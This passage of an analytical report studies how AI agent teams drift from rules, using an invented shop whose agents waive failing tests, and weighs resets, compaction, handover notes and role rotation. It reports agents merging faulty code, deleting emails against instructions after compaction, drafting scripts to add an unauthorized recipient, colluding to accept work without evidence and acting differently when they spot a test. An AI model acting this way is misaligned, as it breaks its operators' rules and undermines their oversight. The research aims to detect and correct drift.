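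To test whether drift came from distance to the instructions, they replaced the detour with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The instructions were then just as far back, but the context held no examples of profit-seeking. Drift was much lower, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still often failed to sell unsuitable shares. To test whether the agent was imitating its past behaviour, they kept the messages it had received and replaced all its replies and actions with random strings. An agent that copied its past behaviour would now produce nonsense and fail to trade. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to do worst here.

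Arike and colleagues call the imitation result "only suggestive" because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. Copying nonsense may also differ from copying a goal. The result on distance seems firmer. If length alone does little harm, shortening an instance's history won't help much unless it also removes the examples of bad practice.

The agents were also worse at selling unsuitable shares they already held than at refusing to buy new ones. The equivalent in the shop would be agents that grant few new waivers but leave old ones in place. The test cases should therefore include some old waivers that an agent ought to revoke.

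These experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* later used the same trading simulation to test GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mostly resisted pressure but often adopted a weaker agent's drift. After a detour like the one in the earlier study, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had trouble returning fully to the main goal. The follow-up examined other possible causes, such as unclear instructions, so the direct comparison of distance with imitation still comes from the older models. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies.

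### Ageing in agents with fixed weights

The record can also deteriorate even if nobody adopts a bad practice. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how agents become less reliable over many sessions although their weights never change. It puts facts in simulated conversations, usually over 50 sessions, and tests agents on them at intervals. Because it has the correct answer for every point in time, it can distinguish four kinds of ageing.

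| Kind of ageing | What goes wrong | How the benchmark recognizes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | Summarizing or rewriting drops a detail | The fact is missing from the memory at the end |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | The fact is still in the memory, but accuracy falls |
| Revision | An outdated version stays in use | The answer gives a different version of a value that has changed |
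| Maintenance | An operation on the agent loses stored facts | More facts are missing than in a matching run without the operation |

The benchmark also tests which step failed. It runs the agent normally, then gives it the right entries from its own memory, and finally gives it the relevant passages from the original conversations. If the agent fails the first run but succeeds in the second, its search was at fault. If it succeeds only in the third, it never stored the fact properly. If it fails all three, the model had the information and misused it.

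In one example, a user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank and another person's app works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's bank, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three had stored the right information but failed to retrieve enough of it, so their retrieval needed repair. The other three had lost the information when they wrote their memories, and needed a fix to that step instead.

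In their one test of routine maintenance, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and kept the model that answers questions. The swap barely affected systems that store and search individual entries, but it often helped or hurt systems in which the model rewrites its own memory. When the weaker GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, retention of early facts was 18 points lower than it would have been without the swap. The reverse swap made it 21 points higher. A newer model wasn't always better. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over one kind of summary from Haiku 4.5, the summary lost 64 points more than it would have without the swap. Results varied widely between simulated histories, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

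AgingBench tests whether agents remember facts such as names and numbers, not whether they follow a norm, and it hasn't tested resets or clear-outs of the memory. But a rule can disappear from a memory the same way a fact can. One notebook that GPT-4o mini maintained lost 86 notes in a single update and had five left. If the shop's rule about failing tests survives only as a line in a summary that a model rewrites every night, a routine upgrade might remove it. The team should also keep the memory-writing model the same during a swap test, or it will be testing two changes at once.

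Repeatedly rewriting a memory can harm performance even when everything that goes into it is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the right solutions to a set of puzzles and had it distil them into lessons, updating the lessons as it went. Its average accuracy on 33 puzzles was 58.5% with no memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. On a smaller set, a memory that GPT-5.4 wrote from all the solutions at once did not lower its accuracy. A team that keeps its raw logs could therefore rebuild the record from them in one pass and include the result in the swap test as another version.

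### What can go wrong with the test

With only 20 cases, waiver rates of 40% and 35% mean eight waivers and seven, so a single chance decision could account for the difference. Even with 200 cases per set-up, a 5-point difference between two separate samples has a margin of error of more than 9 points. Running the same cases in every set-up helps, because the team can look only at the decisions that changed. Suppose the fresh instance investigates 14 failures that the old one waived, and waives four that the old one investigated. That is a net gain of 10 investigations, or 5 points. If the reset had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The 25-point effect of the record is much easier to detect, so 50 cases would probably be enough.

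Published benchmarks have this problem too. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could repair other agents' failed runs. It used 62 failed runs, and none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Running each case several times reduces the noise within it, but the repeats don't count as additional cases.

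Chance also makes it risky to explain individual decisions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it three times out of three without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. It found no link to memory in the other 48%, even though memory was the obvious explanation.

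Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports signs of this in some of its transcripts. An agent that suspects a test might follow the rule more strictly than it does at work, which would make all four rates too low. An agent is less likely to recognize a test that uses real past failures, sent through the ordinary queue, than one that uses invented failures. Asking the agent what the rule is can't replace the test. Several models in *Inherited Goal Drift* could identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task silently depended on a remembered fact than when someone asked for the fact directly.

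The first cell provides a check, because its waiver rate should be close to the live team's on the same failures. If the live team waived 40% of them and the copies waive 20%, the test isn't reproducing the team's behaviour, perhaps because the agents noticed the test or the copies are imperfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies from 24 saved states of a simulated work environment. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed occasionally and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved files left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. No language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much this would change an agent's decisions. But flaky tests can depend on this kind of randomness, so the shop should give every copy the recorded test result.

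The baseline may have drifted too. If the "original" record comes from the second month, it already contains waivers, and the fresh instance might waive 15% of failures with it instead of 5%. The team would then underestimate the effect of the record and blame the weights or the task for the rest. The drift score that Arike and colleagues use has a similar weakness. It compares an agent with its own earlier run, so an agent that strayed in both would appear steady. *Inherited Goal Drift* measures against the stated goal instead. The shop can do the same by taking its rule from the version history before the first waiver. Someone who hasn't worked with the team should decide which failures were real, because the team's own labels may have drifted too.

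### Repeating the test after a remedy

After applying a remedy, the team runs the same cases again with its current instances and record. In the invented example, about 5% of failures should still get a waiver if the team has corrected the record and reset its instances. A result near 15% suggests that old instances are still running, and one near 35% suggests that the norm is still somewhere in the record, perhaps in a template that nobody checked.

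Restarting an agent can change what it does even if nothing else is different. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. They restore the failed run, repeat the agent's original action, let it continue, and subtract the success rate of these placebo runs from the rate after the proposed repair. The shop could run a similar control by restarting an old instance with its full history and the old record. Any improvement would come from the restart or from chance, so the team shouldn't credit it to the remedy.

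A lower waiver rate can also mean that less work gets finished. In the extreme case, agents waive nothing because they refuse every merge. The cases should include some failures that really were flaky, so that the team can see how much time its agents now spend on them. When Canale and Soulis tested models that supervise other agents, they included runs that were going to succeed and deducted five points for every intervention. The right penalty for the shop depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a double refund.

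Some cases should stay out of the first test. Notes about the first test may end up in the shared record, and an agent that has read them can pass the second test without having changed its practice. The team can hold back half its cases and add recent failures to each test, running those failures with the old set-up too so that the comparison stays fair.

A test the next day shows only the immediate effect, but the shop took three months to drift. Repeating the test every month would show whether the waivers return. If they return despite a clean record and new instances, the scheduler's reward for merged changes is an obvious possible cause. How quickly they return also gives the team some evidence about how often to reset.

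## Resetting agents: when, and what to hand over

If the swap test shows that a fresh instance waives fewer failures than the old one, the shop's team has a reason to reset. The main difficulty is that the old instance usually writes much of what its replacement learns about the work.

### The procedure

The team has the old instance stop work and write a handover note, then starts a new instance with an empty context. The new instance reads the original instructions, then the note, and resumes the work.

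Agents are best reset between tasks and with some warning. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let a coding assistant run by itself for tens of hours and reset it every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the assistant to update its memory files. The training environments in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) have stricter rules. When the context is nearly full, the agent has to write a file of limited length about the state of its task, and the software clears the context only if the file is valid. The new context contains only the file's location, so the agent must open the file to find out what it was doing. This check catches missing notes, but misleading ones can still pass.

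The instructions should come before the note because the note describes the task as the old instance understood it. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 on an agent that took up an unrelated, malicious email task after a mid-task reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them. One incident can't show how often this happens or that the reset caused it.

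Zava advises keeping the assignment in a record that the agent can read but not edit. The record should include the objective, the permitted actions, who approved them and when the approval expires. Suppose an agent may read invoices and report on them, but not change them. The note "finish reconciling the invoices" omits that restriction. The software should therefore reload the assignment and check current permissions before it gives the new instance any tools. In the shop, the rule on failing tests should come from the version history, as in the swap test, whatever the note contains.

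A team can rehearse this on a test system by forcing a reset just before the agent uses a tool. Zava would do it once with the approval intact, when the agent should carry on, and once after withdrawing a permission, when the agent should stop and give a reason.

Sometimes an instance crashes before it can write anything. The software in *Forage V2* (2026) first tries to salvage work from the disk, and if that fails, it starts a replacement with a summary suited to the agent's role. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores a log of every event separately from the agent, so a restarted agent can resume from the last one. This is a good way to recover from a crash, but it shouldn't count as a reset if the restarted agent gets its old history back, including any precedents in it.

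### How compaction differs

Compaction summarizes an instance's history in place so that the same instance can continue. Most agent software does this automatically when the context is about 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Resets and compaction both replace a long text with a short one, but after a reset the instructions come from their original source. After compaction, any instruction that the user gave during the conversation survives only if the summary repeats it.

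Summaries often omit rules the agent was given. One of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used asks agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents' scores hardly suffered, because an agent can look up its progress in its own files, but it can't recover a dropped rule that appeared only in the conversation.

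Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do once a rule has disappeared from their context. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and finally a request that broke the rule. None of the seven models complied with the request while the full history was in view, but after a single compaction they complied in 30% of runs. For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the runs where it was missing from the summary and in none where it remained. The summaries were deliberately short, and violations fell to 7% when summaries could run to 300 words, so 30% is probably too high for less severe compaction.

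This has happened outside the laboratory too. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that a Meta director named Yue told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but do nothing until she approved. The agent followed the instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

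In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not destroying a live database. The shop's rule against merging while a test fails is a company rule about how to work, but "Payment test: known flaky, waived" looks like progress on the task, so a summary could easily keep it. Compaction might then keep the newer practice and lose the old rule, although neither study tested a history that contained both.

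Chen's software set the rule aside and restored it after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero in all seven models. Putting the rule in the system message, a part of the prompt that the software preserves, also prevented the increase in violations. Any team that uses compaction should probably do one or the other. This may not be enough for the shop, whose agents waive failures even though they can still read the rule in their instruction file.

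### Anthropic's experience with resets

An engineer at Anthropic describes building whole applications with agents that worked for hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, so resets with a structured handover became essential, though they added complexity, slowed each run and used more tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight".

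All of this concerned whether agents stayed coherent and finished long tasks. Anthropic did not test whether resets remove a drifted norm, and an agent can work coherently for days while waiving every failure it encounters. So a team using a newer model can't conclude from this experience that it no longer needs resets to control drift.

Resets are still sometimes needed, even for coherence. The assistant in *Is this machine playing?* became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops despite compaction. Hourly resets helped, though the researchers expect better models to make them unnecessary. *HandsOffBench* (2026) gave agents everyday projects with many connected subtasks. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a whole project than on the same subtasks alone, and none finished an entire project.

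Romain Froger and colleagues studied sessions without resets in *No Reset*, a 2026 paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Froger's team linked tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, so that conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carried over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable. Training on such sequences improved them, even on kinds of tasks the training hadn't covered. Such training is more an option for developers than for a team like the shop's, but the result suggests later models may need fewer resets.

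It's hard to say how much a reset would have helped in either study, because files and earlier mistakes carried over along with the context. A fresh instance that inherits a wrong calculation from an earlier subtask will get later subtasks wrong too.

### Whether a reminder would do

A reminder takes less effort than a reset and keeps everything the agent has learned. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders in conversations where a language model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this model's probabilities for its next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that was shown the original goal. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

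Drift levelled off. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%, depending on the model. Another language model rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of five to 3.3–3.4.

To estimate where drift levels off, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

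change = a + b × current divergence

The plateau is −a/b, the point where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B in a writing task without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the plateau was about 14.8. With reminders, the estimated plateau rose to 15.7 for this model but fell for the other two.

I think these fits are weaker evidence than they look. A slope near −1 means the next value is roughly the same whatever the current one is. If the divergence is 20, the line predicts about 14.5 for the next turn, and if it is 10, about 15. Random scatter around a constant average would produce the same slope. The data show that divergence didn't climb over a short conversation, but they don't show a gradual approach to a plateau. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and eight turns of rewriting a paragraph are very different from three months of maintaining a shop.

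Whether a reminder can replace a reset probably depends on why the agent strays. If it has stopped attending to the rule, restating the rule should work, as it did in Chen's tests. If it is following its own precedents, the history may still outweigh the rule, as it did for some models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The shop can find out by adding a fifth set-up to its swap test, in which the old instance gets a reminder just before each case. If that instance waives as few failures as a fresh one, a reset would not reduce waivers any further on those cases.

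### How often to reset

Suppose that drift rises quickly after a reset and then levels off, following the curve

drift after t turns = D(1 − e^(−kt))

where D is the plateau and k sets the speed of the approach. If the team resets every T turns, the average drift between resets is

D[1 − (1 − e^(−kT))/(kT)]

In this invented example, D is 0.30, meaning an agent left alone ends up waiving an extra 30% of real failures, and k is 0.1, so each turn closes about a tenth of the remaining gap.

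| Turns between resets | Average drift | Resets per 100 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1 |

Resetting every 50 turns instead of every 100 doubles the number of resets but hardly lowers drift, because the agent still spends most of its time near the plateau. Resetting every 10 turns instead of every 50 lowers average drift by 0.13. If writing and reading the note takes as much work as one ordinary turn, this adds eight turns of work in every hundred. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a waived fault does. In general, resets do little if the interval between them is much longer than 1/k, which is 10 turns here.

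The usefulness of resets depends as much on the shape of the drift curve as on the numbers. With k at 0.1, the slope b in the equation that Dongre and colleagues fitted would be about −0.1, but their slopes were around −1 or steeper. If drift reaches its plateau within a turn or two, as those slopes suggest, no practical schedule of resets could prevent it, and it would be better to lower the plateau with reminders or a change in the task. If drift accelerates instead, resets are more useful than the table suggests. For example, if drift grows with the square of the time since the last reset, halving the interval between resets cuts average drift to a quarter.

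The formula also assumes that a reset brings drift back to zero. In the shop's invented swap test, a reset alone lowered the waiver rate from 40% to 35%, so the formula would apply only to those 5 percentage points. Resetting every 10 turns instead of every 50 would lower the average waiver rate from 39.0% to 36.8%.

A team can measure how its own agents drift between resets by saving copies of instances 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns after a reset, then running the same test cases on each copy with the same record. If the later copies do no worse than the early ones, frequent resets would be a waste.

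### Resetting when a score falls

Resetting agents on a fixed schedule means resetting some that are doing fine. In *Agent Drift*, Rath proposes resetting an agent only when its behaviour becomes unstable. A stability index combines 12 measures, such as how consistent an agent's answers are, which tools it uses and how often people have to step in. Rath treats drift as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The software then gives more work to stable agents and resets the drifting ones by clearing their context and reloading the original prompts.

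All of the results are simulated. Over 200 interactions, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 without any remedy and to 0.84 with this one, which is 63% less drift. Rath didn't simulate resets separately from the change in who gets the work, so we can't tell how much the resets contributed. Adding examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt, which is closer to a reminder than a reset, reduced drift slightly more, by 70%.

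Drift accelerated in this simulation, with the index falling more than twice as fast after 300 interactions as in the first 100. Dongre and colleagues instead found that drift levelled off. The simulation's curve depends on its inputs, and the conversations in Dongre's study were too short to show a late acceleration, so neither result should be used to decide how often a real team resets its agents.

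A stability index might also miss the shop's problem. Its baseline is the agent's own first 20 interactions, so it has the same weakness as the drift score that Arike and colleagues used. The shop would do better to mix old failures with known causes into the ordinary queue and reset an instance that waives too many of them. It would need a fair number of these cases to avoid resetting agents for one unlucky decision.

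### What to hand over

A team can give the new instance the full history, a summary, a list of facts or nothing at all.

| Handover | What the successor gains | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | Everything, including reasons and near misses | It may continue the old practice |
| Summary | The state of the work and the old instance's view of it | Rules drop out and judgements stay in |
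| Facts only | A state of the work that it can check | It may not learn why earlier decisions made sense |
| Nothing | No influence from the old context | It may repeat work and mistakes |

Handing over the full history defeats the purpose of a reset if the history contains the norm, because a successor can pick up the drift from it, as models did in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Keeping the history on disk for occasional use is safer, and Anthropic's event log lets an agent fetch only the events just before a particular moment. But this may not improve the agent's work. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where it was, no model did measurably better than with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The log is still worth keeping for people who need to investigate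 what went wrong.

When an agent is reset with a summary, the model that wrote the summary may matter more than the model that reads it. Chen had three models write summaries and act on each other's. Agents given a summary by GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 to 13% of runs, whichever model was reading it, compared with 33 to 93% for summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summary and 53% with DeepSeek's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but these differences are large. The omissions in these summaries were accidental, and the models that wrote them had no bad habit to pass on, so an instance with forty waivers in its history may write a worse summary.

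A team could ask a separate instance to write the note from the log, and then end that instance too. The separate instance would have read the forty waivers, but it wouldn't have made any of them and wouldn't have to continue the work.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five research agents on a series of tasks, both with their state kept throughout and with their context and workspace wiped after each task, so that a successor got nothing. On average, all five reached good solutions sooner when they kept their state, though the benefit varied a lot between kinds of tasks. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did best when starting from scratch, while the older Sonnet 4.6 gained so much from keeping its state that it nearly caught up. Strong models may therefore lose less from an empty start. The shop would also lose less than these agents did, because its files survive a reset.

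A clean start should also help more when the work it discards is poor. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, tested this by resetting the working environment partway through. The reset helped where agents had been doing badly and hurt where they had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by their scores without a reset, and tasks with unusually low scores tend to score higher on any second attempt. Agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the late stages. The researchers think agents increasingly rely on what they have already built and check it less. If so, a fresh instance might help simply because it has to look at the work again.

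An instance that gets no note still inherits the work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 198 such situations. In each, an earlier agent has declared its work complete although hidden tests still fail. The new agent receives the original request and the faulty work, with no history and no hint that anything is wrong. A shop instance that starts without a note is in much the same position, except that waivers allowed some of the faults.

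### A note for the shop

The case for handing over only facts is partly an inference from these results. A successor needs to know where the work stands, but the old instance's verdicts are the likeliest way for its habits to get through. An ordinary note from the shop might read:

> Discount codes nearly done. Refund test flaky as usual, waived. Carry on with the checkout page.

"Flaky as usual" tells the new instance what to conclude. A factual version takes longer to write:

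> The task is ticket 212, which defines the scope. Percentage discounts work, and their tests passed at 14:10 on the current version. Fixed-amount discounts are not done. The refund test failed at 13:40. I have not rerun it or investigated the failure, and I merged the change. I also sent three test refunds through the live payment system and have cancelled two of them. The payment service repeats a request after 30 seconds without an answer, and I almost sent a refund twice because of this.

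The successor can check nearly all of this, and the line about the refund test now describes an unsolved problem. But the old instance still chooses which facts to include. If it has come to see waivers as normal, it might leave out the refund test, just as an employee might not mention that the office door is never locked. Software should therefore fill in whatever it can, such as failed tests, merges and payments, from the systems that record them. The old instance then only has to add what those systems don't record.

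It also helps to limit the note's length, as the training environments in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* do. Without a limit, a cautious instance could copy much of its history into the note.

### What a reset loses

Near misses are the easiest information to lose in a reset. If the old instance sends a refund twice, there will be a complaint, a ticket and probably a new test, but if it notices the danger in time, no file changes. The lesson then exists only in its context, so the handover note needs an explicit prompt for near misses. The note should also include what almost happened, as the example above does, because a later instance that sees only a rule such as "wait 30 seconds between refunds" may remove the delay to save time.

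The reasons behind ordinary decisions can also matter. When Salle and colleagues removed a model's earlier reasoning before it wrote its summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse without it. A team should therefore test a handover format with the model it uses, and again after changing models.

A reset also means repeating work. The new instance has to read the instructions, find its way around the code and perhaps try an approach that its predecessor had already ruled out. A line about failed approaches in the handover note can save hours, but it can also pass on a mistaken conclusion, such as "investigating the refund test leads nowhere". The note should give the attempt and the result, so that the successor can decide whether to try again.

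Finally, a reset doesn't undo anything the old instance did. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish three situations by what the agent did and whether the cause is still there:

- **The agent only read things, and the cause was a passing error.** Returning it to an earlier point in its history is enough.
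- **The agent only read things, but the cause remains**, such as a misleading document that it will open again. It also needs a warning, or it will go wrong the same way.
- **The agent changed something outside its context.** Someone has to repair each change before the work resumes, and a person must take over if even one change is irreversible.

The shop has the last problem, and the cause also remains, because the next instance can still read the waiver file. The shop has merged faulty code and paid some refunds twice. It can revert the code, but a person has to try to get the money back from customers and may not succeed.

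El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small model to do the diagnosis. It starts from the step where drift seems to have begun and works backwards, listing the changes the agent made and checking whether each can be reversed. Their software lets the agent roll back only if it changed nothing during the drift, and otherwise calls in a person. The method needs a suspected starting point from another detector, and it assumes that every step after the true start is off-task. It therefore suits an agent that suddenly follows a malicious email better than it suits the shop's agents, which did mostly legitimate work with waivers scattered through it.

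The shop can still adopt the list of changes. Before clearing an old instance's context, the team should save the instance's log and review the merges and payments it has made since the first doubtful waiver. Those actions won't be in the successor's context, and the reasons for them may be only in the old instance's.

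## Rotating agents across roles

A team can also keep an instance running and give it a different job. A programmer who moves into testing takes her memory and habits with her, but a team of agents can choose whether an agent keeps its memory when it changes roles.

### Moving an agent or refilling a job

An agent's role usually consists of a prompt, a set of tools and some permissions. In the shop, the worker has a prompt to write code, the reviewer has a prompt to check code, and only the reviewer can approve a merge. The team can give the reviewer's prompt, tools and permissions to a running worker, which then starts reviewing with all its past work in its context. Giving them to an empty instance amounts to a reset. In some teams, such as the one that built Carlini's compiler, agents carry no memory between sessions, so changing an agent's role then would only change its prompt.

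A new role can considerably change what an agent does. *ExRole* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents switched roles in a question-answering team, with 18 combinations of role assignment, speaking order and system design. Agents in the same role chose nearly the same mix of actions, and the differences between roles were 48 to 60 times larger than the differences within a role. But each episode covered a single question, so the experiment didn't test whether a new prompt can override habits an agent has built up over months in an old role.

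Rotation works badly if developers have trained each agent's model for one role. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), two copies of a small model learned together, one to plan and the other to use tools, and swapping their jobs cut their success rate from 96% to 6%. The shop uses one general model in every role, so it doesn't have this problem.

When an agent changes roles, its permissions should change along with its prompt. A worker that becomes a reviewer but can still edit code might repair a change and then approve its own repair. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose roles existed only in prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. Both passed about the same number of tasks, but reviewers tried to edit the worker's code 256 times under prompts alone and 72 times under enforcement.

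It is less clear that assigning roles improves a team's results. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms could form teams as they liked, some were given a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and some had a "CEO" agent that handed out the work. These prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. A task that the agents could do well might have shown more of a difference, but this result gives little reason to expect much from new job titles alone.

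### What a former worker brings

The best argument for letting an agent keep its memory when it changes roles is that a former worker knows which shortcuts to look for. In the shop, a former worker knows that agents copy the reason for a waiver from an earlier entry without rerunning the test. A reviewer that has never done the job would have to discover this. The advantage is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in agents.

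Rotation also breaks up long pairings of worker and reviewer. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly verified each other's work. The agents followed the rules on evidence at first, but over successive episodes they increasingly accepted work without it. The researchers traced this to accurate feedback building up in memory. When an agent rejected work for lack of evidence and the work turned out to be good, it was told that its verdict was wrong, so it lost rewards by following the rule. A reviewer in the shop would learn the same lesson each time it blocked a merge over a failure that proved to be flaky, and it would keep that lesson after a change of partner.

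Something similar may happen to people who review agents' code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 repeat reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals but wouldn't obviously explain why reviewers who became more lenient also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers recommend rotating reviewers but didn't test this.

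### Tests of breaking up a pair

The closest test of rotation in agents is an experiment that replaces one member of a pair. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each check a piece of code and then judge each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of the checks. The logs are thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But a verdict earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether the work was right, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

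Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted against the rule in two episodes. He then resumed each saved history with one change, such as wiping one agent's memory so that a newcomer faced a veteran. When the reward stopped at the same time as the wipe, newcomers never broke the rule, but veterans still broke it in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini veterans broke it more often with their old partners (88% and 100%), so a rule-following newcomer has some influence.

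When the reward continued, many newcomers soon gave in too. Within five episodes, mutual acceptance had returned in 15 of 30 runs with a GPT-6-Luna veteran, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs with a veteran and 4 of 15 without one. It returned in all the DeepSeek pairs, with or without a veteran.

This is fairly strong evidence that an agent's memory carries the habit and that pressure from the task helps it spread. It doesn't test role rotation, because both agents had the same job throughout and every newcomer started with an empty memory. The rule was also impossible to follow, whereas the shop's rule is only slow to follow. That difference may matter, since the veterans almost always rejected faulty work once Cahyono let complete logs through.

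*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "fixed role rotation" with a small Llama model that searched for equations to fit scientific data, using four role prompts such as generator and reviewer. With fixed rotation, it solved 24.4% of 45 tasks on validation data, compared with 31.1% for the full system. That difference is only three tasks, and it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the full system chose roles according to progress and gave each role selected memories. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether moving agents between roles reduces drift.

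### Two pairs in the shop

Suppose the shop has two pairs, each with a worker and a reviewer, and only one pair has drifted. Each worker encounters 100 real test failures a month. A drifted worker asks to waive 80 of them, while a sound worker asks to waive 10. A drifted reviewer grants 90% of requests, while a sound reviewer grants 10%. The drifted pair therefore waives 72 failures a month and the sound pair waives one.

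Now the team moves agents between jobs, and each keeps its memories and its attitude to waivers. If the drifted worker swaps jobs with the sound reviewer, both drifted agents end up reviewing sound workers. If the drifted reviewer swaps with the sound worker instead, both drifted agents end up working under sound reviewers.

| Arrangement | Waivers in each pair | Total out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
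| Before rotation | 72 and 1 | 73 |
| Drifted agents review sound workers | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| Sound agents review drifted workers | 8 and 8 | 16 |

Either swap immediately cuts waivers by at least three quarters, although no agent has changed its attitude. A waiver needs a worker that asks and a reviewer that agrees, and rotation has separated the worker that asked from the reviewer that agreed. A team that repeated its swap test the next day might conclude that it had solved the problem.

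The starting totals are almost the same, but it is much safer to have the sound agents review, because reviewers can influence how workers behave. Under a drifted reviewer, a sound worker finds that nine in ten of its waiver requests succeed and that each one saves hours of work. If both sound workers adopt the habit of asking, the total rises to 144, about twice the original figure. Under a sound reviewer, a drifted worker finds that asking for a waiver rarely helps. If both drifted workers return to the rule, the total falls to two.

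Other experiments suggest that agents do carry norms to new partners. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents read invented histories of how two groups had shared out resources. They favoured their own group when the histories showed it favouring itself, and they applied the pattern to strangers with the same group label. Some models stopped applying it when they could track a particular individual's behaviour, so a new partner's own record might also influence agents in the shop. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that a committed minority of agents can overturn a convention that a larger group has settled on. A drifted agent may be less committed than such a minority, but rotation gives it more colleagues to influence, whereas before the rotation the team could have dealt with the problem by resetting one pair.

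### Getting a warning heard

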